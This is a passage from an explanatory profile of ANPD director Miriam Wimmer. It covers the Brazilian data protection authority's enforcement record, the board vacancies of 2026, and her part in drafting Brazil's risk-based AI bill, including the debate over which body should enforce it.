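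On 25 August 2026, the ANPD announced that it had fined TikTok 153.7 million reais for violations involving children's data (ANPD, 2026). The LGPD caps fines at 50 million reais per violation, so the total must cover several violations. Lorena Coutinho, not Wimmer, was rapporteur for TikTok's appeal over its compliance plan that year.

Wimmer's more routine work as rapporteur in 2025 included handling the creation of the ANPD's ethics commission and a cooperation agreement with SEBRAE, an organisation that supports small businesses. That December she backed Coutinho's proposal on enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, without giving reasons of her own. In *VOTO Nº 16/2025/DIR-LC/CD*, Coutinho (2025) widened one priority from generative AI to AI systems in general, including facial recognition and recommendation systems, and planned 20 inspection activities.

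Her votes are numbered in sequence, and the numbers reached 32 in 2024 and at least 36 in 2025, including votes in which she only agreed with a colleague. The ANPD assigns at least some cases by lot, so the list of her cases is a poor guide to her interests. Her reasoning in the Meta vote is better evidence of her views.

### The board's enforcement record

The board opened 36 sanction cases between November 2020 and October 2026 and concluded eight, leaving 28 pending, according to figures Queiroz took from the ANPD's anniversary report. The board also opened 70 inspections, about 12 a year. These are results of the whole board and its staff, not of Wimmer alone.

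The backlog is partly recent. The ANPD had checked whether 56 companies and public bodies had named a data protection officer and given people a way to contact that officer. In June 2026 it was still considering sanction cases against 21 that had not responded, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). It later opened cases against all 21. That leaves only 15 other cases opened in six years, and if all eight concluded cases were among those 15, the board had finished just over half of them. The figures are better evidence that the ANPD opened few cases than that it left most of them unfinished.

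Counts of the decided cases also differ. TozziniFreire's *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, a law firm's report on 2023 and 2024, already lists nine. Eight ended in sanctions, and the ANPD shelved the other. Seven of the nine concerned public bodies, including the Ministry of Health and the social security agency, INSS. These cases are evidence against any fear that a board with military officers would spare the state, though the consequences were sometimes mild. After a data breach, the ANPD made the INSS publish a notice on the front page of its website but did not fine it, because it was a public authority.

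The ANPD defends its approach as responsive regulation, in which it guides organisations and gives them a chance to correct their practices before punishing them. Wimmer made the same case in 2021. An organisation that corrects its practices quickly may protect people better than one that spends years contesting a fine, and a new regulator with few staff can reach more organisations through guidance. The ANPD had 50 staff in 2021 and 412 in October 2026, though it still depended heavily on temporary workers and people on loan from other bodies.

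Queiroz accepts that this approach can work without fines, but wants figures on how many organisations changed. In the check on 56 organisations, 27 complied in full, eight received warnings and 21 ignored the ANPD until it opened sanction cases. Guidance worked for about half of them, even though the duties were among the simplest in the law. More than a third did not reply, which suggests that guidance needs a credible threat of penalties behind it.

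Guidance also depends on clear rules, and many were still missing. By October 2026 the ANPD had completed or closed two of the 19 items on its agenda for 2025 and 2026. It had published 13 guides, but its rules on AI, biometric data and data sharing by public bodies were unfinished. It had put draft rules on data sharing out for public consultation but, after six years of work, had not issued a final regulation.

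### Vacancies in 2026

By June 2026 the five-member board was one director short because nobody had replaced Arthur Sabbat after his term ended in November 2025. Ortunho's term was due to end in November and Wimmer's in December. Without replacements, only Coutinho and Iagê Miola would remain.

The law on regulatory agencies allows senior staff to fill vacant seats until the Senate approves new directors. The board proposes names, and the president chooses three substitutes and sets their order. In her vote of 24 June, Wimmer proposed three lists, each with the same three superintendents in a different order. They were Lucas Costa dos Anjos, Lucas Borges de Carvalho and Fabrício Guimarães Madruga Lopes. The directors had agreed on the names in May, giving priority to the departments for regulation, inspection and technological innovation. Wimmer asked for a quick written vote because delay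 could harm the ANPD's work, and the other three directors had agreed by 30 June.

In July, *Deadlock over key appointments unlikely to constrain Brazil's privacy watchdog* (Santiago, 2026) reported that there was no guarantee of permanent successors by the end of the year. Santiago did not expect this to hold the ANPD back much, since it had grown stronger and could use temporary directors. Ortunho's term ended on 6 November. By 27 November Miola was signing orders as interim president, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026).

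In her vote, Wimmer counts her own seat among those about to become vacant, and she does not mention a further term for herself or address whether the law would allow one.

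## What part did she play in drafting Brazil's AI bill?

Wimmer was one of 18 members of the commission of jurists that wrote the first version of Brazil's AI bill, and she coordinated its subgroup on rights and governance rules. She was neither chair nor rapporteur of the commission. The members did most of their drafting in private, so it is hard to credit her with any particular article.

### The commission

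By 2022 Congress was considering three bills on AI. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed one, Bill 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. On 17 February 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, created the commission to draft a single text that could replace all three (Senado Federal, 2022). In a message to its first meeting, Pacheco asked who should be legally responsible for events caused by AI, and how to combat the racist potential of facial recognition.

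The existing bills were mostly general principles. Most speakers at the commission's hearings wanted more concrete rules, and civil liability specialists criticised Bill 21/2020 for making liability depend mainly on fault.

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília and at IDP, where Wimmer also teaches, was the rapporteur. Danilo Doneda, who had written with Wimmer about automated decisions in 2021, was another member.

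The commission had 120 days from its first meeting on 30 March, and Pacheco later gave it 120 more. It held 12 panels with more than 50 speakers in April and May, and a two-day international seminar in June. It received 102 written contributions, and Senate staff studied AI regulators in 31 countries. The hearings lasted more than 30 hours according to the commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), though Mendes had put the figure at more than 20 in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

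On 18 May the commission divided the drafting among five subgroups, which all members could join:

| Subgroup | Coordinator |
|---|---|
| Concepts, foundations and principles | Clara Iglesias Keller |
| Rights and governance rules | Miriam Wimmer |
| Risk categories and impact assessment | Bruno Bioni |
| Measures to encourage innovation | Mariana Valente |
| Supervision and enforcement | Danilo Doneda |

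The commission approved the report unanimously on 1 December 2022 and delivered it to the Senate on 6 December. Doneda missed the vote because of illness and died before the delivery. The members dedicated the report to him.

Both dates fell between Wimmer's two terms at the ANPD, so she was not a director when the commission finished its work. The final report still lists her as a member. Pacheco had appointed the jurists by name, so her seat probably did not depend on her ANPD post.

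### What the record attributes to her

Wimmer's fullest recorded statement to the commission is a speech of about three minutes at its first meeting, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Cueva had introduced her as also representing the ANPD. She called her position "a little peculiar" because she was both a jurist and an executive branch official.

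She wanted Brazil to gain the benefits of AI while measuring and reducing its risks, and made four more specific points:

- The commission should hear many sectors, as Congress had done for the Marco Civil da Internet and the LGPD.
- It should also listen to the discussions about AI within the courts and the executive.
- A law on AI should preserve and reinforce the concepts and principles that Brazil had established in the LGPD.
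- Legislation would not settle everything, so there should be room for self-regulation, rules written jointly with industry, codes of conduct and a wider ethical debate.

The final draft is consistent with Wimmer's views. It refers to the LGPD for the correction and deletion of personal data, and leaves penalties under that law in place. It also lets companies write codes of good practice, which the authority may treat as a sign of good faith when it sets a penalty. But other members had similar views. Doneda had already mentioned the LGPD as a model, and Claudia Lima Marques, a consumer law professor who spoke after Wimmer, also wanted to preserve what it had achieved. The resemblance shows that the draft represented Wimmer's opinions well, but not that she put them there.

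Senado Federal's *Reunião 10/06/2022* (2022) records that Wimmer also opened the second day of the international seminar, on 10 June. She chaired that day's first panel, on data protection and AI regulation, and Mendes moderated it. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 8ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists the speakers, who came from the Future of Privacy Forum, the Polytechnic University of Turin, the Africa Digital Rights Hub and the United States Federal Trade Commission.

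Her work as a subgroup coordinator probably mattered more. When Mendes presented the report, she thanked the five coordinators for an especially heavy workload and said they had produced several chapters of the draft. She also called the report a collective work, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022). The subject of Wimmer's subgroup corresponds to the chapter on rights and to much of the chapter on governance, so her influence is most likely there.

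The transcripts don't show how much she wrote. The commission held 13 internal meetings from June to December. At the last public meeting, Cueva said that the members had expressed their opinions intensely in private but very little in public (Senado Federal, *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Wimmer did not speak at that meeting or at the one that approved the report.

### Rights and risks in the draft

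The draft has 45 articles. It combines rights for people affected by AI with duties that become stricter as a system's risk increases. Suppliers have to assess a system's risk category before putting it on the market.

| Risk | Examples | Main consequences | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Subliminal techniques that induce dangerous behaviour; exploitation of people's age or disability to harm them; unfair social scoring by the state | Ban | Strict: the company pays even without fault |
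| High | Credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, medical diagnosis, policing, border control | Impact assessment, automatic logs, reliability tests, measures against bias | Strict |
| Other | Systems outside both lists | Documented risk assessment and basic transparency | The law presumes fault, and the company has to disprove it |

Police could use live facial recognition in public spaces only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it, and only for certain purposes, such as finding missing people or prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years.

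For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans needs an impact assessment for the system, because credit scoring is on the high-risk list. The assessment's conclusions go into a public database, with trade secrets left out. The bank also has to tell applicants that they are dealing with an automated system. A rejected applicant can ask which criteria and data led to the decision, and the bank has 15 days to explain, or 30 in complex cases. The applicant can then contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

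The right to human review would go further than Article 20 of the LGPD, which does not say that the reviewer must be human. The AI draft provides for human intervention or review whenever a decision, prediction or recommendation has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on someone's interests. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the company must find another effective way to reconsider the decision. For decisions that are hard to reverse or could endanger life, a human must be meaningfully involved and make the final decision.

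These rules tie human involvement to a decision's consequences, as Wimmer and Doneda did in their article. The draft leaves out their other test, whether a decision depends on values that a machine cannot know. Both belonged to the commission, so their article probably influenced the text, but it is impossible to tell which of them argued for what.

Under the draft, companies classify their own systems, which is a weakness because they save money by choosing a lower category. To counter this, a public authority could reclassify a system, demand an impact assessment and punish a false classification. The authority could also add uses to the high-risk list after a public consultation. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation, the same ceiling as in the LGPD, and the authority could suspend a system. The scheme therefore depends on the authority having enough staff and expertise to check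 what companies declare.

Juliano Maranhão, another member, said that the draft concentrated on relations between companies, users and people affected by AI, and that other policies would have to address the effects on employment and the environment. The draft covers AI used to hire and manage workers, but not job losses caused by AI. Employment had been the first theme of Wimmer's workshop in 2017.

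### From the draft to Bill 2,338/2023

Pacheco introduced the jurists' proposal as Bill 2,338/2023. In August 2023, also at his request, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it alongside other AI bills. The rapporteur was Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had already handled the three earlier bills and supported creating the commission.

An opinion article published by RedeGN described the jurists' text as strongly inspired by the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. The commission had insisted that its draft was not a transplant of foreign law. Both descriptions are partly right. At the first meeting, Cueva listed practices classed as especially risky in the European proposal, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and the Brazilian draft bans both. But the jurists also gave individual rights a whole chapter and took their definitions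 of direct and indirect discrimination from an inter-American convention against racism, because they considered structural racism central to the risks of AI in Brazil.

Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after receiving almost 200 amendments, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The approved text kept the classification by risk, but senators as well as jurists had shaped it by then, so Wimmer's role in the 2022 draft does not make her responsible for the later version.

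A special committee of the Chamber held hearings in 2025, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied which sectors took part and whether new themes had emerged since the Senate's debate. Regional and international seminars followed from October. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote and made progress conditional on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate would have to consider any changes the Chamber made, so an agreement beforehand could save time. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (Correio do Povo, 2026).

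PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) noted that Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill on 25 August, during the election campaign. The bill appears to have still been waiting in the Chamber in early December 2026, four years after the jurists delivered their draft.

### Who should enforce the rules?

The jurists wanted a central authority to supervise AI but left the executive to choose it. Speakers at the hearings had disagreed about whether to have a central agency or let existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. Mendes argued that someone had to receive the impact assessments, update the high-risk list and check that companies met their duties, and that a central authority would make the law more predictable. The draft required the authority to coordinate with sector regulators.

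In its official comments on the bill in 2023, the ANPD argued that it should be the central authority. The Senate largely adopted this position in its 2024 text, which made the ANPD the coordinator of a national system in which sector regulators would keep powers over their own fields.

Wimmer's own position is less clear. In her opening speech to the commission, she defended the LGPD's principles but did not propose a regulator. Migalhas published the programme of an April 2023 seminar where she was due to speak on rights and duties in AI, but it does not record what she said. She was a director of the ANPD when it asked for the role and may well have agreed, but the request was the institution's position, not a personal statement.

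The first argument for having the ANPD enforce the AI law is that AI and data protection overlap. Many AI systems use personal data, so the ANPD would supervise them under the LGPD even if another body enforced the AI law. Wimmer's 2024 vote against Meta, for example, needed no AI law. Two authorities could give the same company conflicting orders about the same system. The draft also relies on tools the ANPD already knows, including impact assessments, incident reports and fines with the same ceiling.

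But the overlap is only partial. The high-risk list includes autonomous vehicles and the control of water and electricity networks, where the main danger may be a physical accident. A health or transport regulator would understand such systems better than a data protection agency. Letting sector regulators supervise them under common rules is reasonable, but it brings back some of the risk of conflicting orders. The jurists' draft described the authority as the central body for applying the law and required a permanent forum with other regulators, but it included no procedure for settling disagreements between them.

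The ANPD's capacity is a more immediate problem. The authority was already behind with its own rulemaking, including on AI, and the jurists' draft would have given it many more rules to write, a public database to run and companies' risk classifications to check. Its staff has grown since 2021, which makes the task more realistic, and a new agency would have to start from nothing. But these are mainly reasons not to create a new agency. Sector regulators already have staff, and giving the ANPD more duties without more people could also slow its data protection work.

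The ANPD also had an interest in the outcome, because the bill could give it more power, money and influence. That is a reason to judge its arguments on their merits and not treat it as a neutral adviser. The same concern applies to Wimmer, who helped draft the proposal while she was an ANPD director. She mentioned her post at the first meeting, Doneda rather than Wimmer coordinated the subgroup on supervision, and the commission left the choice of authority to the executive. These facts make it less likely that she used the commission to enlarge the ANPD's powers, but she may still have argued for this in the internal meetings, where any member could comment on any chapter.
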